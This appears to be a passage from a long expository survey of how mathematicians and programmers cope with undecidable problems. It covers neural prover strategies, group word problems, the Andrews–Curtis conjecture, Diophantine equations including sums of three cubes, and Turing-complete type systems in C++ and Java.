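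The gains are also smaller for full schedules. On TPTP, a standard library of problems for provers, adding neural strategies to the schedule raised the number of problems solved within about 10 seconds by 12.2%. The gain was only 4.1% when the schedules ran to completion, which took about half an hour per problem for the schedule with neural strategies. The network mostly helps Vampire speed up its search for proofs that other strategies would eventually have found.

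### Which conjectures suit these provers

In algebra, the conjectures that provers have settled fit on one line and rely on a few short axioms. Their proofs are long chains of substitutions, where human intuition is of little help. Sometimes mathematicians can put a more abstract question into this form. *Loops with abelian inner mapping groups* (2015) discusses a conjecture about groups of functions associated with loops. Both its assumptions and its conclusions can be written as equations, although it looks unsuitable for a first-order prover.

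Most mathematics is harder to translate into first-order logic. No set of first-order axioms describes exactly the finite groups, for instance. In the Equational Theories Project, participants had to give the provers the fact that a function from a finite set to itself reaches every element if and only if it never takes the same value twice. This fact led to about 200 new implications for finite tables. Proofs about whole numbers often need induction, which first-order logic can express only through an infinite list of axioms. Vampire can now generate some of these axioms itself, but it still has to find the right one.

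Set theory can express almost all of mathematics in first-order logic, but a short argument on paper may then require a very long proof. The prover also has to choose among thousands of definitions and earlier theorems. Even single steps can be difficult. The Mizar problems in the table come with only the earlier results that the human proof needed, yet the ordinary strategy solved just 31% of them.

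Some questions take more than one query to a prover. In *Proving at Scale for Universal Algebra*, Araújo, Hůla and colleagues study semigroups, which are sets with an associative operation, and ask whether some finite list of equations implies all the equations that hold in a given semigroup. The answer has to account for infinitely many equations. Language-model agents wrote programs and proofs that settled the question for all 15,973 semigroups with six elements, and Lean checked the results. Language-model systems have also been used well beyond algebra. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) discusses one example, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026.

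## How do algebraists compute in groups when the word problem is undecidable?

A *group* is a set with an associative multiplication, an element 1 that changes nothing, and an inverse for every element. Algebraists often describe a group by a *presentation*, which lists generators and the equations, or *relations*, the generators satisfy. For example, the generators a and b with the relations a² = b³ = (ab)² = 1 describe the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle. A *word* is a string of generators and their inverses, such as aba⁻¹. Two words are equal in the group only if their equality follows from the relations.

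The *word problem* for a presentation is to decide whether a given word equals 1. It is semi-decidable, because a program can list every word that the relations make equal to 1 and stop if the given word appears. In the 1950s Pyotr Novikov and William Boone independently proved that some finite presentations have an undecidable word problem.

In 1986 Donald Collins published a presentation with an undecidable word problem that has only 10 generators and 27 relations. It encodes nine rules for replacing one string of letters with another, and no algorithm can tell which strings these rules can turn into aaa. The rule that swaps ac and ca, for example, becomes the relation pacqr = rpcaq, where p, q and r are extra letters that keep track of how the rules are used.

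Some questions about whole groups are also undecidable. Sergei Adian and Michael Rabin proved that no algorithm can tell from a group's finite presentation whether the group is finite, whether its multiplication is commutative, or whether 1 is its only element. Algebraists therefore rely on several methods, each of which works for some presentations.

### Coset enumeration

In 1936 John Todd and Harold Coxeter published a method for finding the size of a finite group by building its multiplication table. For the relations a² = b³ = (ab)² = 1, it goes as follows.

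1. Let point 1 stand for the identity, and let a lead from 1 to a new point 2. Since a² = 1, a leads from 2 back to 1.
2. Let b lead from 1 to 3 and from 3 to 4. Since b³ = 1, b leads from 4 back to 1.
3. In the same way, let b lead from 2 to 5, from 5 to 6 and from 6 back to 2.
4. Follow abab from point 1. The first two letters lead to 2 and then 5. The last b must end at 1, so it starts from 4. Therefore a leads from 5 to 4, and also from 4 to 5.
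5. Follow abab from point 2. The first two letters lead to 1 and then 3, and the last b must start from 6. Therefore a leads from 3 to 6, and also from 6 to 3.

| Point | a leads to | b leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 |

The table is now full, and every relation leads from each point back to itself, so the group has six elements. The table also solves the word problem. From point 1, ba leads to 3 and then 6, while ab² leads to 2, 5 and then 6, so ba = ab².

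For larger groups, each point usually stands for a *coset*, a shifted copy of a chosen subgroup, which makes the table smaller. When a relation implies that two points are the same, the program merges them, which can set off further merges until a huge table shrinks to a few points. If the number of cosets is finite, a systematic enumeration always finishes. But no algorithm can calculate in advance how large the table may become, since that would make it possible to decide whether a group is finite. On an infinite group, an enumeration of all the elements runs forever.

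### Hyperbolic, automatic and one-relator groups

Some infinite groups have fast algorithms for the word problem. In 1912 Max Dehn found one for the groups that describe loops on surfaces. The group of a surface with two holes has four generators and one relation, aba⁻¹b⁻¹cdc⁻¹d⁻¹ = 1. The left side is the *relator*. If a word contains more than half of the relator, Dehn's algorithm replaces that part with something shorter, for instance aba⁻¹b⁻¹c with dcd⁻¹. The relator can be read cyclically from any letter, or backwards with every letter inverted. Dehn proved that in this group a word equals 1 exactly when such replacements, together with cancelling pairs like aa⁻¹, reduce it to the empty word. Every step shortens the word, so the algorithm always stops.

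The algorithm fails for a surface with one hole, whose relation aba⁻¹b⁻¹ = 1 means that a and b commute. The word a²b²a⁻²b⁻² equals 1, but it doesn't contain three consecutive letters of the relator, so the algorithm can't shorten it.

The groups with a finite presentation for which Dehn's algorithm works are the *hyperbolic groups*, which Mikhail Gromov introduced in 1987. We can draw a group as a graph by making each element a point and joining elements that differ by one generator. The group is hyperbolic if every triangle made of shortest paths is thin, meaning that each side stays within a fixed distance, the same for all triangles, of the other two sides. Hyperbolicity is semi-decidable, since an algorithm by Panos Papasoglu confirms it whenever it holds, but no algorithm can confirm every case where it fails.

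*Automatic groups* are a larger class that includes the group of the one-holed surface. Their word problem can be solved in time at most proportional to the square of the word's length. Finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states and no other memory, can recognise a standard form for each element of these groups and check whether two standard forms differ by a single generator. Derek Holt's program KBMAG looks for these automata using Knuth–Bendix completion. Completion may never finish, so KBMAG builds candidate automata from the rules it has found so far and then checks whether they are correct.

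Wilhelm Magnus proved in 1932 that the word problem is decidable for every presentation with one relation. His method replaces the relation with shorter ones. For example, if the relation is bab⁻¹ = a², we can write a₀ for a and a₁ for bab⁻¹. The relation becomes a₁ = a₀², which no longer contains b. This shows that bab⁻¹ commutes with a, because a₁ is a power of a₀. Longer relations can need many rounds of rewriting, and the method can be extremely slow.

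### Running two searches at once

When none of these methods applies, algebraists usually run two searches side by side, one for a proof that the word equals 1 and one for a *finite quotient* in which it does not. To find such a quotient, they try to assign a permutation to each generator so that all the relations hold. If the permutations for the word combine to something other than the identity, the word cannot equal 1.

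For example, take the infinite group with generators a and b and relations a² = b³ = 1, and ask whether a and b commute. Let a swap the numbers 1 and 2, and let b send 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. These permutations satisfy both relations. Starting from 1, doing a and then b leads to 3, while doing b and then a leads back to 1, so a and b do not commute.

One of the two searches always succeeds if the group is *residually finite*, meaning that every element other than 1 differs from 1 in some finite quotient. The paired search therefore decides the word problem for such groups. Many familiar groups are residually finite, including every group generated by finitely many invertible matrices of numbers.

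For other groups, both searches can run forever. Gilbert Baumslag and Donald Solitar found a simple example in 1962, with the single relation ba²b⁻¹ = a³. The question is again whether bab⁻¹ commutes with a. In any finite quotient, a has some finite order n. The relation implies that a² and a³ have the same order, so n is divisible by neither 2 nor 3. Since n is odd, a is a power of a², so bab⁻¹ is a power of ba²b⁻¹ = a³ and commutes with a. No finite quotient can therefore show that bab⁻¹ and a don't commute.

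The answer is still no, and Magnus's method shows why. In the new letters, the relation is a₁² = a₀³. If a₁ is the swap and a₀ is the three-step cycle, the two permutations above satisfy this relation but do not commute, so a₁ and a₀ do not commute in the group it defines. By Magnus's theory, the original group contains that group, so bab⁻¹ and a do not commute either.

The paired search can also fail in hyperbolic groups, although Dehn's algorithm solves their word problem. In January 2026, *Incubulable hyperbolic 3-pseudomanifold groups* still called it a well-known question whether all hyperbolic groups are residually finite. OpenAI settled it in September by constructing one that is not. Sandhu and Thom (2026), in *An example of a non-sofic hyperbolic group*, built on this to construct a hyperbolic group in which permutations that only nearly satisfy the relations still cannot distinguish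 every element from 1. *Non-sofic Tarski monsters* (2026) explains that their work implies the existence of a hyperbolic group with more than one element whose only finite quotient is the trivial group. A search for a finite quotient would fail there on every word. This is unlikely to matter in practice soon, since the presentation that Sandhu and Thom give for their own group has more than 10¹³² generators.

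### The Fibonacci groups

The *Fibonacci groups* show how instances that look alike can need different methods. The nth group has n generators arranged in a circle, and the product of any two consecutive generators equals the next one. For n = 5, the relations are ab = c, bc = d, cd = e, de = a and ea = b. John Conway asked in 1965 whether this group has exactly 11 elements.

The group has at least 11 elements. To see this, assign the numbers 1, 4, 5, 9 and 3 to the five generators and add them on a clock with 11 hours. Then 1 + 4 = 5, 4 + 5 = 9, 5 + 9 = 3, 9 + 3 = 1 and 3 + 1 = 4, so all five relations hold. A hand calculation shows that the group has no other elements. For n = 7 the group has 29 elements, a result found by computer in the 1970s using coset enumeration.

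Enumeration cannot prove that a group is infinite, so the infinite cases needed other arguments. Roger Lyndon proved that the group is infinite for every n from 11 upwards by showing that its relations overlap too little for it to be finite. For even n from 6 upwards, the group is also infinite because its elements act as symmetries that repeat a pattern throughout a three-dimensional space. This is ordinary space for n = 6 and hyperbolic space for larger even n.

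The last case was n = 9. In 1979 George Havas, J. S. Richardson and Leon Sterling found a finite quotient with 152 × 5⁷⁴¹ elements, so coset enumeration could not list the whole group. Mike Newman proved in 1990 that the group is infinite, using a theorem that groups with few relations for their number of generators have ever larger finite quotients. In 1995 Holt found another proof with KBMAG, whose automata accepted infinitely many standard forms. Those automata also solve the word problem for this group.

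### The Andrews–Curtis problem

The *trivial group* has only one element, 1. In 1965 James Andrews and Morton Curtis conjectured that three kinds of move are enough to reduce any presentation of it with as many relators as generators to the obvious one, whose relators are the generators themselves. The moves are inverting a relator, multiplying it by another relator, and putting a word before it and the word's inverse after it.

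The shortest presentation with two generators for which nobody knows the answer is AK(3), named after Selman Akbulut and Robion Kirby. Its relations are x³ = y⁴ and xyx = yxy, and its relators have 13 letters in total. It is easy to prove that the group is trivial. The second relation gives y = (xy)x(xy)⁻¹, so y³ = (xy)x³(xy)⁻¹. Replacing x³ with y⁴ turns the right side into xy⁴x⁻¹, and replacing y⁴ with x³ turns that into x³, which is y⁴. So y³ = y⁴ and y = 1. The second relation then becomes x² = x, so x = 1. This proof uses x³ = y⁴ three times, but an Andrews–Curtis move overwrites the relator it changes, so a search cannot keep a copy of the original to reuse.

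In *What makes math problems hard for reinforcement learning* (2024), Shehper, Medina-Mardones and colleagues tested search methods on 1,190 presentations from a family that Charles Miller and Paul Schupp introduced. These have the relations x⁻¹yⁿx = yⁿ⁺¹ and x = w, where n is at most 7 and w is a word of at most seven letters in which the exponents of x add up to 0. Breadth-first search tries all short sequences of moves before longer ones. Greedy search continues from the shortest presentation found so far. The researchers also trained a neural network by reinforcement learning, with a large reward for reaching the trivial presentation.

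In *The Two-Hump Problem*, Fagan, Tarquini and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with larger moves, each of which inserts one relator into the other at a point where letters cancel. With these moves, greedy search needed to visit only 614 presentations per problem to match the earlier results, which had required visiting up to a million.

| Method | Moves | Solved out of 1,190 |
|---|---|---|
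| Breadth-first search | Elementary | 278 |
| Trained network, fixed limit on moves | Elementary | 431 |
| Greedy search | Elementary | 533 |
| Trained network, best run | Larger | 610 |
| Greedy search | Larger | 640 |

Greedy search with the larger moves solved most of these problems quickly or not at all. It solved 604 after visiting at most 10,000 presentations for each. Raising the limit to a million solved 36 more, and raising it to ten million solved no others. Fagan and colleagues sorted the remaining 550 into 261 classes. The presentations in a class can be turned into one another, so settling one settles them all.

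Fagan and colleagues conclude that further progress will require methods that learn. Their results support this only weakly, because the network never solved a presentation that greedy search had missed, although it did find much shorter solutions to hard problems. In the 2024 experiments, a network whose move limit increased during training solved two presentations that greedy search had missed, with solutions of 195 and 381 moves.

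Greedy search solved every case with n = 1, so Shehper and colleagues looked for a general proof and found a short one that covers infinitely many presentations. When n = 1, the first relation can be written as yx = xy². Applying it repeatedly moves every x in w to the left and every x⁻¹ to the right, until the second relation simplifies to x = yᵇ for some whole number b. The first relation then becomes y = y², so y = 1.

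A failed search is weak evidence that no solution exists. Martin Bridson and Boris Lishak independently proved that some presentations can be reduced, but only by sequences whose length grows faster than any exponential function of the presentation's length. AK(3) is not one of the presentations they studied, but its shortest solution, if it has one, could be far longer than any search has reached.

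The usual second search, for a finite quotient, cannot prove that the moves fail for AK(3) or the hard presentations with 14 letters. Carreras (2026), in *Machine-checkable equivalence certificates at the length-14 Andrews-Curtis frontier*, points out that by an earlier theorem, the relators of these presentations can be reduced to the generators in every finite quotient. General theorem provers did not help either. Prover9 could not rediscover a known solution of 167 moves in two hours.

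Shehper and colleagues found six presentations with 14 letters that greedy search could not solve. They stated that four of these were equivalent to AK(3) but did not publish the moves. Carreras published sequences of moves for two of the four, which a small program can check in under a second, and linked the remaining four of the six presentations in two pairs. None of the six has been reduced to the trivial presentation.

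Mathematicians have settled other cases by proof, without any search. A presentation can be drawn as a shape with a loop for each generator and a disc for each relator. In *The stable Andrews-Curtis conjecture and thickenable presentations of the trivial group*, Lackenby (2026) proves the conjecture for all presentations whose shape can be thickened into a three-dimensional space.

A weaker version of the conjecture also allows moves that add or remove a generator together with a matching relator. Shehper and colleagues announced a proof that AK(3) satisfies this version, and Lisitsa (2025), in *Stable Andrews-Curtis trivialization of AK(3) revisited*, used Prover9 to give a second. Shehper and colleagues then found that they had built on a claim from a 2002 paper that depended on a misprint. On 25 November 2026, Fagan and McCammond (2026), in *Fake surfaces for some potential Andrews-Curtis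 counterexamples*, still listed AK(3) as unsettled even for the weaker version, and thought the conjecture was probably false.

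## How are Diophantine equations solved when no general method exists?

A *Diophantine equation* is a polynomial equation with integer coefficients whose solutions must also be integers. In 1900 David Hilbert asked, as the tenth of his 23 problems, for a procedure to determine whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, proved that no such procedure exists. Number theorists therefore use many methods that each work on only some equations, and none has yet solved certain equations with only a few short terms.

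### How an equation can describe a computation

A program can search for a solution to a Diophantine equation and halt if it finds one. Conversely, Matiyasevich's theorem shows that for any program, there is a Diophantine equation that has a solution exactly when the program halts. An algorithm that could decide whether every Diophantine equation has a solution would therefore solve the halting problem.

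The proof encodes a whole run of the program in a few huge numbers. Suppose a counter takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. Written as digits with the latest value first, they form the number 3210. Dropping the latest value and shifting the rest one place to the left gives 2100, and adding 1110 gives 3210 again. This one equation checks that the counter rose by 1 at every step. A longer run needs more digits and a base larger than 10, but no more equations.

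The number of digits depends on the number of steps, so these equations contain unknown exponents. Davis, Putnam and Robinson proved in 1961 that equations with unknown exponents can describe any computation. Matiyasevich then removed the exponents by using Fibonacci numbers, which grow exponentially but satisfy polynomial equations. Pell's equation also works. For example, the positive solutions of x² − 2y² = 1 are (3, 2), (17, 12), (99, 70) and so on, each nearly six times as large as the one before.

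Extra variables can lower the degree of an equation to 4. To rewrite x⁵ = y + 1, let u = x² and v = u², so that the equation becomes vx = y + 1. A sum of squares is zero only if every square is zero, so all three conditions fit into one equation:

(u − x²)² + (v − u²)² + (vx − y − 1)² = 0.

In 1982 James Jones showed that when the variables are natural numbers, the problem is undecidable for equations of degree 4 with 58 variables and for equations of degree about 10⁴⁵ with 9 variables. Zhi-Wei Sun later proved that 11 variables are enough for undecidability when they can be any integers.

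| Equations | Can an algorithm decide whether an integer solution exists? |
|---|---|
| One variable | Yes |
| Degree 1 or 2, any number of variables | Yes |
| Degree 3, two variables | Yes |
| Degree 4 or more, two variables | Unknown |
| Degree 3, three or more variables | Unknown |
| Degree 4, any number of variables | No |
| Any degree, 11 variables | No |

### Proving that there are no solutions

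The simplest proofs that an equation has no integer solutions use remainders. Every cube is a multiple of 9, or one more or one less than a multiple of 9, so a sum of three cubes is at most 3 away from a multiple of 9. The equation x³ + y³ + z³ = 32 therefore has no solution, because the nearest multiple of 9 to 32 is 36, which is 4 away. Number theorists call this kind of barrier a *local obstruction*.

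Some equations have no solutions even though no local obstruction exists. One is y² = x³ + 7, which can be satisfied for remainders after division by any number. If x were even, x³ + 7 would leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 8, which no square does, so x is odd. Adding 1 to both sides gives

y² + 1 = x³ + 8 = (x + 2)((x − 1)² + 3).

Because x is odd, the last factor is 3 more than a multiple of 4, so it has a prime factor that is also 3 more than a multiple of 4. But no such prime divides a number of the form y² + 1. This fact is part of the theory of quadratic reciprocity, which determines which numbers leave the same remainder as a square when divided by a given prime. Grechuk and Ratcliffe (2026) used a similar law for cubes in *On the shortest open cubic equations* to prove that 4x³ + 3xy² + z³ + 2 = 0 has no solutions.

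*Descent*, which Pierre de Fermat used in the 17th century, relies on the same principle as a ranking function. If integers x, y and z satisfy x³ + 2y³ + 4z³ = 0, then x must be even because the other two terms are. Substituting x = 2u and dividing by 2 gives y³ + 2z³ + 4u³ = 0, which has the same form, so y is even, and then z is too. Halving all three numbers therefore gives another integer solution, and the halving can be repeated forever. Only zero can be halved forever without leaving the integers, so x = y = z = 0 is the only solution.

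### Listing all the solutions

For some equations, a proof can limit the size of the solutions, so a finite search is enough. One example is x³ + 2y³ = 33. If y is large, −x/y must differ from the cube root of 2 by only about 7/|y|³. In 1964 Alan Baker proved that a fraction with denominator q always differs from this root by more than 1/(10⁶q^2.955). Together, these bounds imply that |y| is less than about 10¹⁵². That is too many values to try one by one, but when |y| is more than about 14, −x/y is so close to the root that it must come from the root's continued fraction, a standard sequence of best approximations. Only about 300 of these have denominators below the limit, and a computer can test them all quickly.

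From 1966, Baker found limits on the size of integer solutions to many other equations in two variables. These limits are often enormous. For y² = x³ + k, his first limit on x and y was e raised to the power (10¹⁰|k|)^10000. Later methods can often reduce such limits enough to make a search possible.

The equation y² = x³ − 2 describes an *elliptic curve*, on which known rational solutions lead to new ones. The tangent to the curve at (3, 5) has slope 27/10 and meets the curve again at (129/100, 383/1000). A line through two different points works in the same way. Louis Mordell proved in 1922 that all the rational points on such a curve can be generated from a finite number of them. The *rank* is the number of independent generating points that each produce infinitely many others. Programs usually find a lower bound on the rank by searching for points and an upper bound by a form of descent.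 If the two bounds agree, they give the rank, and combining the generating points with Baker's bounds yields all the integer solutions, which here are (3, 5) and (3, −5).

A curve's *genus* is a measure of its complexity, and elliptic curves have genus 1. Gerd Faltings proved in 1983 that curves of higher genus have only finitely many rational points, but his proof gives no way to list them. Claude Chabauty had found a method in 1941 that works when the rank of a group associated with the curve is less than the genus. In 1985, Robert Coleman used this method to limit the number of rational points. When the method applies, a curve of genus g has at most N + 2g − 2 rational points, where N is the number of points on the curve when numbers are replaced by their remainders after division by a suitable prime p.

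The curve y² = x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 5)(x − 6) has genus 2 and rank 1. Modulo p = 7 it has N = 8 points, including one at infinity, so it has at most 10 rational points. A short search finds all 10: the point at infinity, the five with y = 0, and (3, ±6) and (10, ±120). If the rank is at least the genus, or if the limit is higher than the number of points found, number theorists need another argument.

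### Sums of three cubes

Solutions to the equation x³ + y³ + z³ = k can be hard to find even when they almost certainly exist. In 1953 Mordell asked whether 3 is a sum of three cubes in any way other than 1³ + 1³ + 1³ and 4³ + 4³ + (−5)³. The next year J. C. P. Miller and M. F. C. Woollett began a computer search covering every k up to 100. In 1992 Roger Heath-Brown conjectured that every k without the local obstruction above has infinitely many solutions. By 2016, searches had covered all numbers up to 10¹⁵, but 13 values of k below 1,000, the smallest being 33 and 42, still had no known solution.

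In *Cracking the problem with 33*, Booker (2019) refined an earlier search method that reduces the three unknowns to two. The case k = 48, which has a much smaller solution, shows how it works.

1. Rewrite the equation as x³ + y³ = 48 − z³. The left side equals (x + y)(x² − xy + y²), so x + y must divide 48 − z³.
2. Choose a value for x + y, say 5. Then z³ must leave the same remainder as 48 when divided by 5, which happens only if z leaves a remainder of 2. This rules out four-fifths of the values of z.
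3. Try the others. For z = −23, 48 − z³ is 12,215, which is 5 × 2,443. So x + y = 5 and x² − xy + y² = 2,443, which together give xy = −806. The numbers are 31 and −26.

The last step gives integers only if a certain expression is a perfect square, and tests on remainders quickly exclude most values of z. The method assumes that z is the smallest of the three numbers in absolute value, and treats a few special cases separately. For example, when y = z, the equation for 33 becomes x³ + 2y³ = 33, which has no integer solutions.

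The running time is almost proportional to the limit on the smallest number, while the other two can be much larger. Booker searched up to 10¹⁶ for k = 33, 42 and 3, using about 23 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). Booker found that 33 is the sum of the cubes of 8,866,128,975,287,528, −8,778,405,442,862,239 and −2,736,111,468,807,040, but found nothing new for 42 or 3.

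In September 2019, Booker and Sutherland extended the search to 10¹⁷ on a network of about 500,000 personal computers (*On a question of Mordell*, 2020). They found that 42 is the sum of the cubes of −80,538,738,812,075,974, 80,435,758,145,817,515 and 12,602,123,297,335,631. The smallest in absolute value is only 26% above Booker's earlier limit. A further search answered Mordell's question with a new solution for 3, in which two of the numbers have 21 digits. Together these searches took several hundred core-years but finished within weeks. By January 2021, seven values below 1,000 remained unsolved: 114, 390, 627, 633, 732, 921 and 975.

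### Why 114 is still open

No solution for 114 was known in early December 2026. Booker and Sutherland's searches found none whose smallest number is at most 10¹⁷, and a partial search went up to 10¹⁹. They hesitate to treat this as proof because a computer error could hide a solution. When they checked the range below their new solution for 3, they detected errors in 5 of 155,579 runs and had to repeat those 5.

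A rough count suggests why a solution should exist. There are about N³ ways to choose three numbers of size about N, and the sums of their cubes are also spread over a range of about N³. The expected number of sums that equal a given target k is therefore about the same for N = 1,000 as for N = 1,000,000. Each extra digit adds the same amount to the expected number of solutions, so the total grows without limit, though very slowly. The amount depends on k, because remainders make some values harder to reach. It is about 0.26 solutions per digit for 42 and 0.13 for 114.

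This argument agrees well with the data, though it is not a proof. Booker and Sutherland compared it with the known solutions for values of k up to 1,000. After they adjusted one constant, the predicted count was never off by more than 42, although the count rose to almost 12,000.

*Finding three integer cubes that sum to 114* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that uses the problem as a test for AI, estimates that a search as large as those so far had about an 8% chance of finding nothing. The failure is slightly unlucky, but not strong evidence against a solution. For an even chance of success, the search would have to reach numbers about 140,000 times larger, and the work would grow by about the same factor. Reciprocity laws greatly speed up the search for some values of k, but they remove less than 4% of the candidates for 114. Grantham and Walsh's *Representing integers as a sum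 of three cubes* (2022) presents a different method based on elliptic curves, but Epoch AI reports that it also failed for 114 despite substantial effort.

The obstacle may have nothing to do with undecidability. If Heath-Brown's conjecture is true, a trivial algorithm decides which numbers k are sums of three cubes by answering "no" if k leaves a remainder of 4 or 5 when divided by 9 and "yes" otherwise, though it doesn't find the cubes. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a newsletter about research on small programs that are hard to analyse, classes such equations as "energy vampires", because people expect them to be solvable but only with a great deal of computation. The question of whether 114 is a sum of three cubes could be independent of the usual axioms only if the answer is no, since a solution would be a proof.

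### Taking equations in order of size

Mathematicians usually choose equations to study because they are famous or belong to a useful family, which makes it hard to judge how widely their methods apply. Grechuk (2021), in *Diophantine equations*, proposed working through all equations in order of size. He calculates an equation's size by moving every term to one side, making every coefficient positive, replacing each variable with 2 and adding up the terms. For example, x³ + y³ + z³ − 114 = 0 has size 8 + 8 + 8 + 114 = 138. There are finitely many equations of each size if those that differ only in the names of their variables are counted as the same.

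By April 2022, Grechuk had determined whether a solution exists for every equation of size below 31, and for all but one of size 31. Grechuk maintains a list of the smallest open equations in *A systematic approach to Diophantine equations* (2024). By 30 October 2026, the question of whether a solution exists had been settled for every equation of size up to 33, but three of size 34 remained open. Harder questions about smaller equations also remain open.

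| Question | A smallest open equation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an integer solution? | x³ + y²z² − y² + 6 = 0 | 34 |
| Is there a solution in positive integers? | x²y² + x = z³ | 26 |
| Are there infinitely many integer solutions? | z² + y²z + x³ − 2 = 0 | 22 |

The equation for 114 is far from the smallest open one, although people have worked on it much more than on most equations on the list.

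Progress has become much faster. In April 2024 the list contained 205 equations from a book by Grechuk, covering several kinds of question. Mathematicians had settled 21 of them by January 2026 and another 124 by the end of October, many with the help of language models, which left 60. The settled equations include a few that Grechuk removed after deciding that an existing description of the solutions was good enough.

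Some of these results are solutions too large for a simple search to find. Avi Eisenberg used Claude Opus 5.5 to solve y²z + yz² = x³ + x² + 3x − 1, then the smallest open equation of degree 3. All three numbers in the solution have 14 digits. Other results are proofs that no solution exists. Eugene Go used GPT-6 Astra Pro to prove this for 30 equations in two variables, including y³ + xy = x⁴ + 4.

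Models have also helped find formulas that produce infinitely many solutions. Jamal Agbanwa used ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to find one for z² + y²z + 2x³ + 1 = 0 that gives a solution for every odd number r. It gives x = 1, y = −2 and z = −1 for r = 1, and x = −1,159, y = 18 and z = 55,639 for r = 3. Such a formula may take a lot of ingenuity to find, but it can be checked with ordinary algebra.

These successes are less informative about how models would do on famous problems, since some of the equations may have been open mainly because few people had tried them. According to BusyBeaverWiki, Shawn Ligocki, who studies small programs, thinks nobody had put much effort into the smallest open equations.

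### Other number systems

Hilbert's question can also be asked about other number systems, such as the numbers a + b∛2 + c∛4 with integers a, b and c. These form a *ring of integers*, a larger system in which addition, subtraction and multiplication work much as they do for ordinary integers. The problem could be easier in the larger ring, since an equation with no ordinary integer solution may have one there.

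To prove that the problem is still undecidable, mathematicians look for equations that are solvable in the larger ring only when a chosen variable is an ordinary integer. Adding these equations for every variable turns a question about ordinary integers into one about the larger ring, so an algorithm for the larger ring would also solve Hilbert's original problem.

Pell's equation made it possible to pick out the ordinary integers with equations in some rings. Poonen, in *Using elliptic curves of rank one*, showed that an elliptic curve could replace Pell's equation if the curve has rank 1 over both the larger number system and a smaller one in which equations can already pick out the integers. Proving that suitable curves always exist was difficult because enlarging the number system can introduce new points and raise the rank.

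Koymans and Pagano (2024), in *Hilbert's tenth problem via additive combinatorics*, overcame this difficulty by using results about patterns in prime numbers to construct curves whose rank does not grow. They proved that the problem is undecidable for the ring of integers of every number field, and more generally for every infinite ring generated by finitely many elements. About two months later, Levent Alpöge, Manjul Bhargava, Wei Ho and Ari Shnidman published a similar result on ranks, which gave another proof of undecidability for rings of integers.

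The rational numbers are not covered, because no finite set of fractions generates all the others by addition, subtraction and multiplication. It is still unknown whether an algorithm can decide which equations have rational solutions. *Using Indices of Points on an Elliptic Curve* (2009) shows how to encode the integers in some very large rings of fractions, in which certain primes may not divide the denominators. Poonen found a formula that picks out the integers among all the rationals, but it uses "for every" as well as "there is", and an equation can express only "there is". If a conjecture by Barry Mazur is true, no equation can pick out the integers, and a proof of undecidability would need a different approach.

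Small individual cases are open here too. Grechuk's list includes x⁴ + x³y − y⁴ + y³z + z⁴ = 0, for which nobody knows whether there is an integer solution other than x = y = z = 0. Dividing by z⁴ turns this into the question of whether x⁴ + x³y − y⁴ + y³ + 1 = 0 has a rational solution.

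## Why do programmers tolerate undecidable type systems?

A type checker is the part of a compiler that determines what kind of data each expression represents and rejects code that combines them incorrectly, such as by dividing a number by a piece of text. Programmers run it many times a day and expect an answer within seconds, so language designers long treated decidability as a basic requirement. The ML family of languages met it with the Hindley–Milner type system, in which an algorithm can infer every type without type annotations. Many popular languages no longer meet it. *Java Generics are Turing Complete* (Grigore, 2016) lists C++, Scala, OCaml and Haskell with extensions, and adds Java.

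Programmers tolerate undecidable type systems mainly because it causes them little trouble when a type checker fails to reach an answer. Even decidable type checkers reject some programs that would have worked, so programmers are used to rewriting such code. Unlike a number theorist, who can't swap a hard equation for an easier one, a programmer can usually change the code.

### Computing with C++ templates

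A C++ template is a pattern from which the compiler generates code, for instance for lists of any kind of data. Templates can also take numbers and refer to themselves:

```
template<int N> struct Sum { enum { value = N + Sum<N-1>::value }; };
template<> struct Sum<0> { enum { value = 0 }; };
```

The first line defines the value of Sum<N> as N plus the value of Sum<N-1>, and the second makes an exception for 0. Suppose a program uses the value of Sum<3>.

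1. The compiler needs Sum<2>, which needs Sum<1>, which needs Sum<0>.
2. The second line gives 0 for Sum<0>.
3. Working backwards, the compiler gets 1, 3 and finally 6.

The finished program contains the number 6 and does no addition when it runs. Without the second line, the compiler would go on to Sum<-1>, Sum<-2> and so on.

In 1994, Erwin Unruh showed the C++ standards committee a program that made the compiler print prime numbers in its error messages. Stanford's *Handout 12 Metaprogramming* explains how a similar program works. For each number, the compiler calculates 1 if the number is prime and 0 if not, then tries to convert the result to a memory address. C++ allows this conversion only for 0, so every prime causes an error.

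Veldhuizen's *C++ Templates are Turing Complete* sketches a proof that templates can simulate any Turing machine. Each configuration of the machine becomes a type that records the state, the scanned symbol and the tape on either side. To define each type, the compiler first has to define the next. If nothing limits the compiler, no algorithm can always tell whether it will finish.

### Subtyping in Java

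One type is a *subtype* of another if a program can use a value of the first wherever it expects the second, as integers are a subtype of numbers. In the early 1990s Benjamin Pierce proved that subtyping is undecidable in a small language with *bounded polymorphism*, where a function can work for every subtype of a given type, called the bound. To compare the types of two such functions, a checker compares their bounds in reverse order, then compares the rest of the types under one of the bounds. This second comparison can lead to one larger than the original.

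Java has a similar reversal. Something that accepts any number also accepts integers, so "accepts numbers" is a subtype of "accepts integers". Java programmers express this with `? super`, and N<A> is a subtype of N<? super B> exactly when B is a subtype of A. Andrew Kennedy and Pierce studied declarations like this one in 2007:

```
interface N<X> {}
interface C<X> extends N<N<? super C<C<X>>>> {}
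```

Let Z be any type, and ask whether C<Z> is a subtype of N<? super C<Z>>.

1. By its declaration, C<Z> is a kind of N<N<? super C<C<Z>>>>. Comparing this with N<? super C<Z>> reverses the order, so the new question is whether C<Z> is a subtype of N<? super C<C<Z>>>.
2. The same reasoning turns this into whether C<C<Z>> is a subtype of N<? super C<C<Z>>>.

That is the original question with C<Z> in place of Z, so the search continues forever with longer and longer types. A checker could detect this pattern, but Grigore proved that no test catches every endless search. In his construction, the two types being compared hold the two parts of a Turing machine's tape, and the declarations encode its rules. The code passes the type checker exactly when the machine halts. Kennedy and Pierce had proved undecidability only for a system with a kind of inheritance that Java forbids, and had conjectured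 that undecidability required it.

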